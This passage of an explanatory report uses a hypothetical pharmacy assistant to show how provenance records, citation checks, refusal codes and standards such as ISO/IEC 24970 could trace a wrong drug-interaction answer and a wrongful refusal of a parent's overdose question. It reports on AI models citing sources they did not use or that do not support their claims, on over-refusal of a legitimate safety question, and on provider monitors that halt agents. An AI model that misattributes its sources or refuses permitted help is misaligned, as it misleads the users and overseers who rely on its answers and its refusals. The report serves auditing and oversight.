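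The graph has no link to show that the reply was derived from edition 3. Under PROV-DM, derivation requires more than a chain of use and production. For example, if a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. W3C does not specify how to establish a derivation, so a harness that automatically adds this link for every passage in the prompt records more than the evidence supports.

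PROV-DM also has no relation for one text supporting or contradicting another, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes. Its invalidation relation fits poorly because an invalidated entity no longer exists, while the outdated leaflet was still in the database for the search to find. The survey redefines invalidation as a mark on a record that still exists but should no longer serve as evidence. If edition 3 had carried this mark, the harness could have skipped it.

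The pharmacy and the provider will each hold part of this graph. PROV-DM lets each of them put its statements in a named bundle and record who wrote the bundle and when, so a reader can tell who recorded each link.

Most of the graph is easy to collect. Souza and colleagues wrapped the model call in a small piece of code that saves the prompt, the response and the model's name and settings, and marked each tool so that the system records its inputs and outputs. They demonstrated this on a planned metal-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model chooses the settings for each layer and its earlier choices affect later ones. The live link between sensors and simulation was still under development, so the demonstration shows that the records fit together, but not how well they help find real errors.

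### What content credentials add

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) instead attaches the record to the output. Its Content Credentials are signed records designed mainly for images, audio and video. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), the credential of a newly generated file must contain at least an action ("created"), the time, the tool that made the file and a source type that marks the file as AI output. A hash ties the credential to the file. The maker can add a disclosure with the type and name of the model and the degree of human oversight. The maker can also list inputs such as the prompt, reference images and the random seed, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information.

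Text can carry a credential too. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, implements three methods from version 2.4 of the C2PA specification. One of them hides the credential in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. According to a document on the website of the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text, this use of the characters breaks the standard's rules.

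The pharmacy could therefore sign its reply to request A. Anyone could then check which assistant produced the text and when, and that nobody had altered it, but not why the answer was wrong. The pharmacy might list edition 3 among the inputs, but C2PA treats inputs as context for the output, not as material the output is made from. The white paper describes no field for the passages that the harness dropped, for intermediate reasoning, or for whether a passage supports a sentence. C2PA (2025) also says that a credential does not establish whether the provenance data is true, only whether it is well formed and free from tampering, so the credential on a dangerous answer would still be valid.

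### Do cited sources support the claims?

Citations are usually the closest thing a text answer has to a record of its sources. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes between a citation's correctness (whether the source supports the claim) and its faithfulness (whether the model used the source to produce the claim). If a model generates a claim from what it learned in training and then finds a document that supports it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

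Correctness is the easier property to test, and models do poorly on it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues tested seven models in 2025 and found that 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figure for whole responses is higher because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported.

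Seo and colleagues ran a much larger test. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten search-equipped models from five providers, fetched the cited pages where they could, and had gpt-4o-mini rate how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% distorted the source. Most citations were either fully supported by the page or had no basis in it. The type of source was unsuitable for the topic in 27.1% of citations, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, distorted the source in 42.3% of its citations and chose an unsuitable one in 8.0%, while the rates for a Claude Haiku model were 12.3% and 30.1%.

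The rating model agreed well with human annotators, but it compared each sentence with the page the researchers had downloaded. The answering model's search tool may have returned only an extract or an earlier version of that page. Some apparent distortions could therefore be faithful reports of text the researchers never saw. A deployer that logs the passage its search tool returns can rule this out for its own system.

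A strict check of this type would have flagged request A, because edition 3 doesn't mention lithium and so cannot support the claim that lithium and ibuprofen are safe together. A lenient checker might accept the claim because the leaflet lists risky combinations and lithium is not among them. The log should therefore record the rule the checker applied. If edition 3 had stated that the combination was safe, the citation would have passed even the strict check, and only the version field would have pointed to the problem.

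Automated checks can fail in simpler ways. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) first used a program to label citations as real, fabricated or unverifiable. It reports that a blind check by hand of 20 citations labelled real found 8 fabricated. In a larger check of 6,852 citations labelled real, the label did not hold up for 29.5%. All 6,852 came from answers in which a missed fabrication could have changed the study's result, so the rate for all citations may differ.

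Language models can do worse than guessing when asked whether a reference exists. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and averaged 38% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 88% of the valid references. GPT-4o-mini did far better in Seo and colleagues' test, but its task was easier because it received the source text and only had to compare. A log entry such as "citation verified: yes" is of little use unless the log also records what did the checking and the text it checked.

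### Did the model use the source it cites?

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested faithfulness by tampering with the sources. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, about 2,000 questions with five passages each, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again, leaving the originally cited passage in the prompt.

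In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The planted words caused every move, because without them the prompt was identical to the original and the model, which always chose the most likely token, gave its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often, though the test could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

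In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, four matching words redirected roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. They conclude that this share of citations is unfaithful, but the experiment does not show what the model relied on in the original run. A citation that stayed in place may also be unfaithful, if the model could have answered without the source.

To find out which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal state make it start a citation, Van Dort and Heuss ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of that state from one run to the other. Whether the model started a citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. When they amplified the parts involved by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests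 that a citation can be triggered by a process that runs alongside the production of the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and short factual questions, and larger models may work differently.

The pharmacy cannot look inside a rented model, but it can replay request A. It could collect ten replies to the original prompt, ten with edition 3 removed and ten with the current leaflet in its place. If the assistant stops calling the combination safe when edition 3 is gone, edition 3 influenced the answer. If nothing changes, the result is less clear, because another passage may have had the same effect. The pharmacy should log the finding as inferred, along with the number of runs. The test is possible only while the provider still offers the same model version.

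### Summaries, memory and other agents

All this assumes the leaflet's text reaches the model unchanged. An agent that runs for longer rewrites its material as it works, and each rewrite can lose the source. Suppose the pharmacy gives its assistant a memory, and after request A the assistant stores "customer can take ibuprofen with lithium". A month later, after the pharmacy has deleted edition 3, the customer asks about a cold remedy that contains ibuprofen, and the harness adds the stored sentence to the prompt. The new trace contains that sentence, which looks like a fact about the customer, but not the outdated leaflet it came from.

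Shah and Kathrotia specify a record for each point at which the harness moves or rewrites such material. The harness writes it, because the model may misreport what it read. The table applies their fields to the pharmacy:

| Transfer | How the source gets lost | What the harness should record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising a long conversation | The summary keeps the advice but drops the leaflet's identifier or the customer's mention of lithium | Which identifiers and user requirements survived; a hash of the full transcript and a pointer to it |
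| Writing to memory | The stored sentence has no source | Identifiers, hashes and labels of the source text; who wrote the entry; the result of any check |
| Merging memories | A leaflet's statement and a customer's guess become one fact | Identifiers of the merged entries; how much authority the result has; which entries it replaces or revokes |
| Recalling a memory | An old conclusion enters the prompt as if it were evidence | Hash of the recalled entry; the decision to admit it |
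| Handing work to another agent | The other agent returns a conclusion without its documents | The task, sources, labels and permissions passed on; the result returned, with its hash and labels |

Each record contains the identifiers of a step's inputs and outputs, so an investigator can match the output of one step with the input of the next. For the cold remedy, the investigator could trace the recalled sentence back to the memory entry, then to the reply in request A, and then to edition 3. When the pharmacy withdraws the leaflet, it could also trace the records forward and revoke the memory entry before anyone relies on it.

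Trust labels need a rule for summaries that mix trusted and untrusted sources. If a summary takes the lowest label among its sources, a single forum post makes the whole summary untrusted, but if it takes the highest, claims from the post are trusted as much as those from a leaflet. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or labelling each claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* adds that a memory should show whether it is a raw observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision. For example, "customer takes lithium" is something the customer said, while "customer can take ibuprofen with lithium" is the assistant's inference, so a later prompt should not present them as equally reliable.

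Deployers will probably have to build much of this themselves. The survey found that every memory system it reviewed at least partly supported tracing what the system stored and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicts between memories or checked them against evidence. The survey was not exhaustive, so better systems may exist. The pharmacy also cannot trace a memory to its source if it has deleted the original conversation, so Shah and Kathrotia want that conversation kept for as long as the memory exists.

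## How can a log record a refusal?

In request B, the parent who asked about a paracetamol overdose got only a one-line apology, and the pharmacy's monitoring counted the exchange as a success. For anyone to find the case later, the log needs a refusal event, which records a decision by a model, filter or tool not to carry out a request. How easily the pharmacy can log one depends on where the refusal happened, because some refusals reach the harness with a clear code while others look just like answers.

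### Refusals the model writes itself

When a model writes its own refusal, such as "I can't help with that", the log usually records it as ordinary text with a normal stop reason. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* reference page lists 17 reasons why a model may have stopped writing, but none of them means that the model declined. A written refusal is therefore presumably returned with "STOP", the value for a natural end.

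OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to getting replies in a fixed data format, explains that a refusal may not fit the format the developer asked for, so the response carries it in a separate field called "refusal". Developers using GPT-4o complained on OpenAI's forum, in *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, that the field stayed empty when the model refused in ordinary text. One of them got the field to work by requiring a strict format. Newer models may behave differently, but an empty field does not prove that the model answered.

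A model can also give only part of the help requested. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's move away from training models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. They consider that choice a poor fit for questions a model can answer safely in general terms but not in detail. For request B, a model trained to give safe partial answers might tell the parent to call a poison centre at once and leave out the dose. That could be the best reply available, or it could omit something the parent needed. In either case, the provider returns no code to mark the answer as partial, and the log shows a completed answer.

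### Refusals by a filter

Filters usually return a code, but its form differs between companies and even between two interfaces from the same company. The table draws on *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Google's *Safety and content filters* (for the older generateContent interface) and Google's *Safety settings* (for the newer Interactions interface).

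| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, generateContent | Google, Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter blocks the prompt | Error, for example with the code "cyber_policy" | Stop reason "refusal", no content | "blockReason" in the prompt feedback | HTTP 400 with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" |
| Filter stops the reply | Finish reason "content_filter"; text may be partial | Stop reason "refusal"; partial text to discard | Finish reason such as "SAFETY"; content cleared | HTTP 400 with the code "safety"; content withheld |
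| Detail about the reason | The code | Category and explanation, both null if no named category fits | Probability and severity scores for each category, if the filter is on | Code and message |

A monitor that counts failed requests would detect a block in Google's newer interface, which returns HTTP 400, a web code for a failed request. It would miss the same block in the older interface, which returned the success code 200, according to a 2024 reply in the Google forum thread *FinishReason*. It would also miss Anthropic's filter refusals, even in bulk submissions, where Anthropic lists a refused request among the succeeded results.

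A code for a blocked request doesn't always mean that the request was dangerous. Google's *API errors* groups "safety" with "recitation", for copyright restrictions, and "language", for a language the model doesn't support. Of Anthropic's five categories, one covers requests that could help build competing AI models, and another covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. If the pharmacy's harness recorded all of these as "unsafe request", the log would overstate how many customers had asked for something harmful.

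Software between the provider and the log can change the code as well. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, reports an Anthropic refusal as "content_filter" and keeps the details in another field, according to the institute. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate values for filtered content, guardrail interventions and refusals. Two deployers could log the same event under different names. The harness should store the provider's original code next to its own label so that a later reader can reclassify the events.

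Some refusals have little to do with the question. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an identifier that a deployer can attach to each end user. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it answers all later GPT-5 requests from that user with an "identifier blocked" error. *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if a deployer sends no identifiers, suspicious activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access to certain models temporarily. A harmless question would then fail because of what someone else had asked. *Safety checks* also describes a delayed reply that never starts because an extra check failed, but gives no code for this case. In the pharmacy's log, such a refusal could look like a dropped connection.

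### Requests that another model answers

A provider may pass a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, notes that the switch appeared in a notice to the user and in the response's model field. A log that records only the model the deployer requested would not show the switch.

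Developers can have Anthropic's API retry a refused request on another Claude model. If the second model answers, the final response has an ordinary stop reason. The refusal is still recorded in a "fallback" block, which names both models and the refusal category, and in a list of attempts under the usage data. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model. Anthropic notes that these replies have no fallback block because no model declined them, so only the model name and the list of attempts show the change. A harness that searches these replies for the word "refusal" will find nothing, even though an earlier refusal caused the switch.

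### Actions that a tool or monitor refuses

Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant place orders, and the assistant tries to order a prescription medicine for a customer without a prescription. The ordering tool should reject the call. No provider's code will record this because the rule belongs to the pharmacy, so the pharmacy's harness has to log the proposed order, the rule that stopped it and the tool's response. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives similar advice for security work. It recommends reviewing each tool call against the approved scope before it runs, denying calls that fall outside it, and keeping audit logs.

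Providers can also stop an agent from outside. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread the user's instructions. A blocked request returns HTTP 403 with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". The review runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the system detects a problem, and stopping the agent doesn't undo that action. OpenAI can send the deployer an alert with a field called "request_paused". The value "true" means only that the system registered a block, so the deployer must check its own tool records to see whether the agent stopped. OpenAI says these alerts are not a complete audit history. The log therefore needs to record what had already happened as well as the refusal.

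### Detecting refusals in ordinary text

To count the refusals that carry no code, the pharmacy has to classify the text of the replies. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" is simple but unreliable. It would flag "I can't find any interaction between these two medicines", which is an answer, and miss "Please speak to your pharmacist", which may be a refusal. A second model can judge each reply together with its question, but it needs at least three labels (answered, partly answered and declined) so that partial help isn't counted as one of the other two. Reply length is a poor guide because even an empty reply may not be a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes cases where the model ended its turn without writing anything, often because of how the developer had arranged the messages.

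Anthropic advises developers to monitor how often refusals occur, but the check it describes looks for the stop reason, so it misses refusals written in the reply text. The pharmacy would also learn little from a classifier's published accuracy, because the result depends on how the pharmacy's own model words refusals and how rare they are. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 replies, 200 are written refusals. A classifier that catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of answers would flag 180 refusals and 196 answers, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Its overall accuracy would still be 97.8%, slightly below the 98% a program would get by labelling every reply "answered" and finding no refusals.

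Such a classifier can still be useful for estimating the total. If r is the share of replies it flags, s the share of refusals it catches and f the share of answers it wrongly flags, then:

true share of refusals = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.02, which gives the correct total of 200. The pharmacy gets s and f by having people label a random sample of replies, and it must repeat this whenever the model changes, since a new model may decline in different words. The estimate doesn't show which replies were refusals, so someone looking for request B's equivalent in ordinary text would still have to read through the flagged replies.

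### One attempt, one outcome

If a harness logs an event only when something goes wrong, nobody can tell when an event is missing. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a record format with at least two events for every request. Version 04, dated October 2026, is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it.

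Before any safety check begins, the system must write an ATTEMPT, which records that a request arrived. Otherwise it could run the check first and leave the request out of the log if the result would be embarrassing. It then writes exactly one outcome: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced content, or ERROR if it failed for a technical reason. The system signs each event and should register it with a transparency service, a separately run, append-only register that returns a receipt.

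In request B, the harness would write the ATTEMPT before sending the prompt to the provider, and the DENY once the provider reported the block. With invented values and shortened identifiers:

| Claim | Status | ATTEMPT | DENY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| event-type | Required | ATTEMPT | DENY |
| event-id | Required | b-01 | b-02 |
| timestamp | Required | 21:14:05 | 21:14:08 |
| issuer | Required | Pharmacy's assistant | Pharmacy's assistant |
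| prompt-hash | Required | SHA-256 hash of the prompt | |
| input-type | Required | text | |
| attempt-id | Required | | b-01 |
| session-id, actor-hash | Optional | Codes for the conversation and the customer | |
| model-id, policy-id | Optional | Dated model version; name of the content policy | |
| risk-category | Optional | | HARM_TO_OTHERS |
| risk-score | Optional | | Left out; the provider returned none |
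| refusal-reason | Optional | | "Reply blocked by provider's filter" |
| human-override | Optional | | false |

An ATTEMPT event can also hold hashes of images or other files sent with the request. A GENERATE event must include the attempt-id and can add a hash of the output, while an ERROR event can add an error code and message. The pharmacy defined the category in the table itself, as deployers may do. Kamimura's sample list mostly covers harmful images, hate, self-harm and copyright, and its closest match to request B is "OTHER".

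The required claims alone would show that the assistant refused a text request at 21:14, but not who decided or why. The format forbids storing the original prompt, to keep harmful material out of the audit log. A hash can't be turned back into the question, although someone with a list of likely questions could test each one against it. The pharmacy would have to keep the parent's question in a separate store with its own access controls, which seems compatible with the rule's purpose.

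The format permits extra claims, and several would be useful for request B:

| Field | Entry for request B | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided | Provider's safety filter | Telling the filter from the model, the harness or a tool |
| Stage | After the model wrote a reply, before the parent saw it | Checking whether any text got out |
| Original code | Stop reason, category and HTTP status as returned | Correcting a wrong label later |
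| Models | Version requested and version that answered | Finding requests that went to another model |
| Filter version | Not returned by provider | Comparing refusals before and after an update |
| Shown to user | One-line apology, no emergency number | Judging the harm |
| Effects | None; no tool had run | Finding actions that finished before the refusal |
| Review | Pharmacist: legitimate question, wrongly refused | Measuring errors |

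With some providers, a log does not need a separate entry for the filter version. Google, for example, does not update a model's adjustable filters after releasing the model, so the model version also identifies the version of those filters.

### Counting attempts and outcomes

Kamimura calls the rule of one outcome per attempt the completeness invariant:

|ATTEMPT| = |DENY| + |GENERATE| + |ERROR|

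The bars stand for the number of events of each type. Suppose the pharmacy's log for one day holds 1,000 attempts, 940 generated replies, 52 denials and 5 errors. The outcomes add up to 997, so three attempts have no recorded outcome. These requests may still be running or waiting for a person to review them. The harness may also have crashed, or someone may have left out an outcome on purpose. An auditor can look up the three attempts by their identifiers and ask what happened.

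The totals are only a first check, because they still match if one attempt has two outcomes and another has none. The auditor therefore has to pair every outcome with its attempt. Kamimura assigns this task to the auditor, not the transparency service.

Even a perfect pairing has a serious weakness, because it cannot reveal that someone deleted an attempt together with its outcome. Suppose the pharmacy finds that the three open requests were crashes and records them as errors, which gives 1,000 = 940 + 52 + 8. An employee then deletes ten dangerous replies and their attempts. The log now holds 990 attempts and 930 + 52 + 8 = 990 outcomes, and every outcome still matches an attempt. Kamimura acknowledges that such a deletion preserves the invariant. To detect it, an auditor needs a count of events from outside the edited log, such as the transparency service's own register.

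The equation also holds when outcomes are mislabeled. A simple harness might log every response with the success code 200 as GENERATE and every failed request as ERROR. It would log filter refusals as generated replies with Anthropic's models and as errors with Google's newer interface. The sums would still match, but the log would show no refusals.

Some requests don't fit the three outcomes well. If one model declines and another answers, logging a single GENERATE hides the refusal, while logging two separate attempts makes one customer look like two. Partial help counts as GENERATE. If a pharmacist overturns a refusal after the harness has logged it, the harness can't add a GENERATE to the same attempt without breaking the rule. It would have to start a new attempt, which it could link to the first through the optional session identifier or a claim of its own.

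### What the format can prove

Kamimura acknowledges most of the format's limits. A system that bypasses logging leaves no ATTEMPT, and nothing in the format can reveal the missing request. Version 04 no longer states that logging before the safety check "prevents" selective logging, only that a registered attempt without an outcome will be visible. A recorded refusal shows that the system reported a refusal at a certain time, but not that the refusal was right. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation. His own organisation has published a trial version, but nobody has assessed it against these claims, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted such records as evidence.

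The draft gives one incident as its motivation. Kamimura says that in January 2026 xAI's chatbot, Grok, generated millions of harmful images while xAI maintained that its moderation was working, and that outsiders had no way to check. He cites no reporting for the number of images or for xAI's statements, so both rest on his account.

If the account is accurate, the proposed records would have helped with only part of the problem. If the provider had registered every event, outsiders could have counted how often the system refused, and a handful of denials among millions of images would have suggested that moderation was not working. A person who found a harmful image could have compared its hash with the logged output hashes to show that the system had made it. But output hashes are optional, and cropping or compressing an image changes its hash. The log could not have shown how many of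 the images were harmful, because a GENERATE event has no standard field for risk. A provider that wanted to hide the images could also have left those requests out of the log.

### Refused actions in planned tests

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual IETF draft, covers agents that take actions. It records planned attacks on a test copy of the system that controls an agent, whereas Kamimura's format records requests from real users. For each attack, a signed document called a refusal digest contains a description of the attack, the system's exact refusal error message, and the complete list of events from the attempt. The digest also names the event types that would have appeared if the attack had succeeded. A reader checks the signatures and confirms that none of those event types is on the list.

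The pharmacy could test its ordering assistant this way. The attack would be an attempt to order a prescription medicine without a prescription, and the forbidden event might be "OrderPlaced". If the order goes through, the digest records an "unexpected pass". The digest is still valid because it accurately records the failed test, so a reader has to check the results as well as the signature.

An operator could try to publish one good test run again and again. To counter this, Sabey has each run derive its identifiers and the order of some steps from a value called a seed, so an old list of events won't match a new seed. Since the operator chooses the seed, a reader also has to check that it is new. Sabey recommends calculating each seed from the previous digest, which links the runs in a chain.

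The operator still runs and signs its own tests. The digest doesn't prove that the test copy matches the system in use, and it doesn't cover other attacks or the time between runs. The pharmacy would learn nothing about request B from it. Kamimura describes the two formats as complementary. A deployer whose assistant both answers questions and places orders could use one for live requests and the other for tests.

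### Measuring wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance

Refusing request B was an error, and so was any reply that told a would-be poisoner how much to use. A filter can always reduce one kind of error by making more of the other. For example, a filter that blocks everything never helps a poisoner, but it turns away every worried parent. A log that lets people measure only one kind of error can therefore make a bad filter look good.

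Take the day with 940 replies and 52 denials. Pharmacists read all 52 refused questions and judge that 30 were legitimate. They also read a random tenth of the replies, 94 in all, and find one that the assistant should have refused. Scaled up, that suggests about ten such replies:

| | Answered | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should have been answered | About 930 | 30 |
| Should have been refused | About 10 | 22 |

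The assistant wrongly refused 30 of 960 legitimate questions, or about 3%, and wrongly answered about 10 of 32 harmful ones, or 31%. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on one case in a sample of 94 of the 940 replies. The total could be anywhere from one to about 54, which gives a wrongful compliance rate between 4% and 71%. Pharmacists can read all the refusals because there are so few, but the harmful replies are scattered among hundreds of good ones.

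Filter scores for the answered requests would make the search less work, because pharmacists could read a larger share of the replies that the filter nearly blocked, as long as they corrected the totals for the uneven sampling. Deployers often don't have these scores. Google's adjustable filters are off by default, and the generateContent interface returns no safety data when they are off. Anthropic's refusal details are empty for every response that isn't a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, developers can request moderation scores along with the generated text. These could serve as a substitute, but they may not match the scores of the filters that block requests.

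Providers acknowledge wrongful refusals but give few numbers. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of its five categories. It charges for some requests refused before any output, but only in the three categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. Request B would probably fall under "general_harms", which is not one of the three. OpenAI cautions in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. The pharmacy's log should make the same distinction. "HARM_TO_OTHERS" is only the pharmacy's label for a request that the filter blocked. Without the pharmacist's review beside the label, anyone who later receives the record, including the police, could read it as a finding about the parent.

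The review is also limited because the provider withheld the model's reply. The pharmacy's staff can read the parent's question and decide that it deserved an answer, but only the provider can check whether the reply was safe.

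## What do logging standards ask for?

An engineer deciding which fields the pharmacy's log needs would probably look for a standard first, and three are especially relevant. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in all kinds of AI systems. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and connects it to the EU's AI Act. OpenTelemetry's conventions are the only ones written specifically for generative AI. The first two describe what a log must make possible and leave most of its content to the organisation. OpenTelemetry names exact fields but doesn't require anyone to fill them in.

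### The triggers in ISO/IEC 24970

A joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote the November 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and national standards bodies voted on it until February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on June 5 that the standard had just reached the final draft stage, the last before publication. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists the German version as a final draft.

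Most of the text is behind a paywall. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a 56-page German and English edition of the 2025 draft, costs at least €105.20. The free sample ends partway through clause 6, which covers the design of the logging system. Only headings and summaries are public for the later clauses on triggers, content and access, and the final draft may differ from them.

A trigger is a condition that makes the system write a log entry. The contents list has three groups of them, which would apply to the pharmacy roughly as follows:

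| Group | Triggers listed | Request A (lithium) | Request B (paracetamol) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Software error, outlier input, potential attack, user request, outcome of the request, transmission of user information | Request and outcome | Request and outcome |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attack, unwanted bias, out-of-domain input, model drift, logging for model development | Probably none | Probably none |
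| Human oversight | Interventions and audits by people | None until a pharmacist reviews the answer | None until a pharmacist reviews the refusal |

The separate triggers for a request and its outcome resemble the paired events in Kamimura's refusal format. But the headings don't show whether a refusal counts as a distinct outcome, or whether every request must have exactly one outcome.

The wrong answer in request A might also count as a software error, which the draft defines as an erroneous result from using a software product. That would make little difference, because a trigger works only if something detects the condition, and nothing in the pharmacy's system compared the answer with a current leaflet.

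### What an entry must hold, and who may read it

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the clauses that the free sample leaves out. According to VDE, logs must record an error's code, message, severity, impact and context. They must also record how the system handled the error, including the operation that failed, any retries or fallbacks, what the user was told, and any escalation or recovery. Logs must also hold timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. VDE presents all of this as required, but the draft has a separate clause for recommended information, so some items may be optional. The free sample says only that entries "should" have timestamps, and ISO uses "should" for recommendations.

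This list fits request B if the harness treats the blocked reply as an error. The entry would then include the provider's code, any switch to another model and the one-line apology. The list fits request A poorly because no operation failed. VDE's summary has no item for a leaflet's edition or the system's confidence in an answer, though the sample mentions the use of stored or external data as something a system can log.

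Each organisation needs a governance scheme that determines who can read, write or delete logs. VDE says that a third party may have access only if it has permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. It adds that organisations should keep logs long term only if they need them for legal or regulatory purposes.

Separate clauses cover access for "AI users" and "AI providers", and these terms are easy to misread. The draft defines an AI provider as an organisation whose products or services use AI systems. The pharmacy fits that definition, and it is also an AI user because it uses the rented model. A rule on providers' access could therefore apply to the pharmacy as well as to the company behind the model.

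The draft ends with an information model, a sample data structure for log entries. The model is "informative", meaning that nobody has to follow it. Two companies could therefore both comply with the draft and still produce logs that an investigator would have to convert before combining.

### Risk decides what to log

Under ISO/IEC 24970, an organisation uses its risk management system to identify what could go wrong, then selects the events to log on that basis. If the pharmacy's risk analysis included outdated leaflets, the log would presumably have to show which edition the search returned. But the pharmacy could follow the procedure correctly and have no record of the edition if nobody had thought of that risk.

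This is a weakness for incident investigation, because the log matters most when something unexpected happens. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft's introduction that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. There is still a good case for the approach, because a fixed list of fields for every AI system would be too long for a thermostat and too short for a medical assistant, and each extra field takes up storage and reduces privacy.

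The draft partly compensates by requiring a written justification. The technical documentation must explain the criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of timestamps, and any limits due to privacy or storage. It must also specify how the system handles failures, such as a log that runs out of memory. An auditor could therefore ask the pharmacy why it left out leaflet editions, and if the pharmacy had never considered them, that would at least be visible as a gap in the risk analysis.

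Logging functions must make it possible to trace connections between events only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The pharmacy could therefore argue that its stock checker poses no risk to health, and never pass the trace identifier to the other company.

### What the European draft adds

*AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) is a May 2026 draft from the European standards committee, CEN. National bodies began reviewing it on May 28, and CEN plans to publish the standard in May 2027. The free sample stops partway through a table on traceability levels, so for most of the detailed requirements, only the headings are public.

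The draft European standard refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for parts of its requirements. Smith says this division is deliberate. The international standard provides the technical foundations, and the European one relates them to the AI Act, whose Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically.

Traceability here requires logs that let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. Request A might pass both tests, because the assistant was the approved version and answering questions about medicines was its purpose. A log could therefore support traceability in this sense without showing where the dangerous advice came from, unless the provider had treated the leaflet database as part of the approved version.

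The provider must choose a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose and the hazards the provider has identified. "Provider" includes an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so the pharmacy may have to make this choice even though it rents the model.

The level depends on the answers to questions about each hazardous situation, meaning one that exposes people to a possible source of harm. The first is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The free sample ends there, so it doesn't include the other questions or what people must attribute the harm to.

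Lithium poisoning can cause permanent nerve damage and may take weeks to appear, so a seven-day log would be too short under this rule. The rule doesn't set a number of days, so the provider has to estimate how long a harm could stay hidden and how long it could take to establish the cause. That makes more sense than a single period for every AI system, but a provider that underestimates the delay may discover its mistake only after deleting the log.

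DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the contents list of the German edition, shows the types of events to log:

- events that help analyse hazardous situations
- events that may indicate a substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects the system's legal compliance or changes its intended purpose
- events for monitoring the system after it reaches the market
- events that help deployers monitor its operation

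Another clause requires providers to reassess the list continually. If a complaint revealed that the leaflet was outdated, the pharmacy would have a reason to start logging the leaflet's edition. That would help with the next case, but the record of request A would still be incomplete.

Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a fixed minimum. VDE lists what the AI Act requires these systems to log: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This is a small provenance record because it identifies the source the system searched and the input that produced the result. A comparable minimum for the pharmacy might be the leaflet edition, the question and the name of any pharmacist who checked the answer. It would have preserved the crucial evidence in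 request A even if nobody had foreseen the problem.

### When an expected answer does not come

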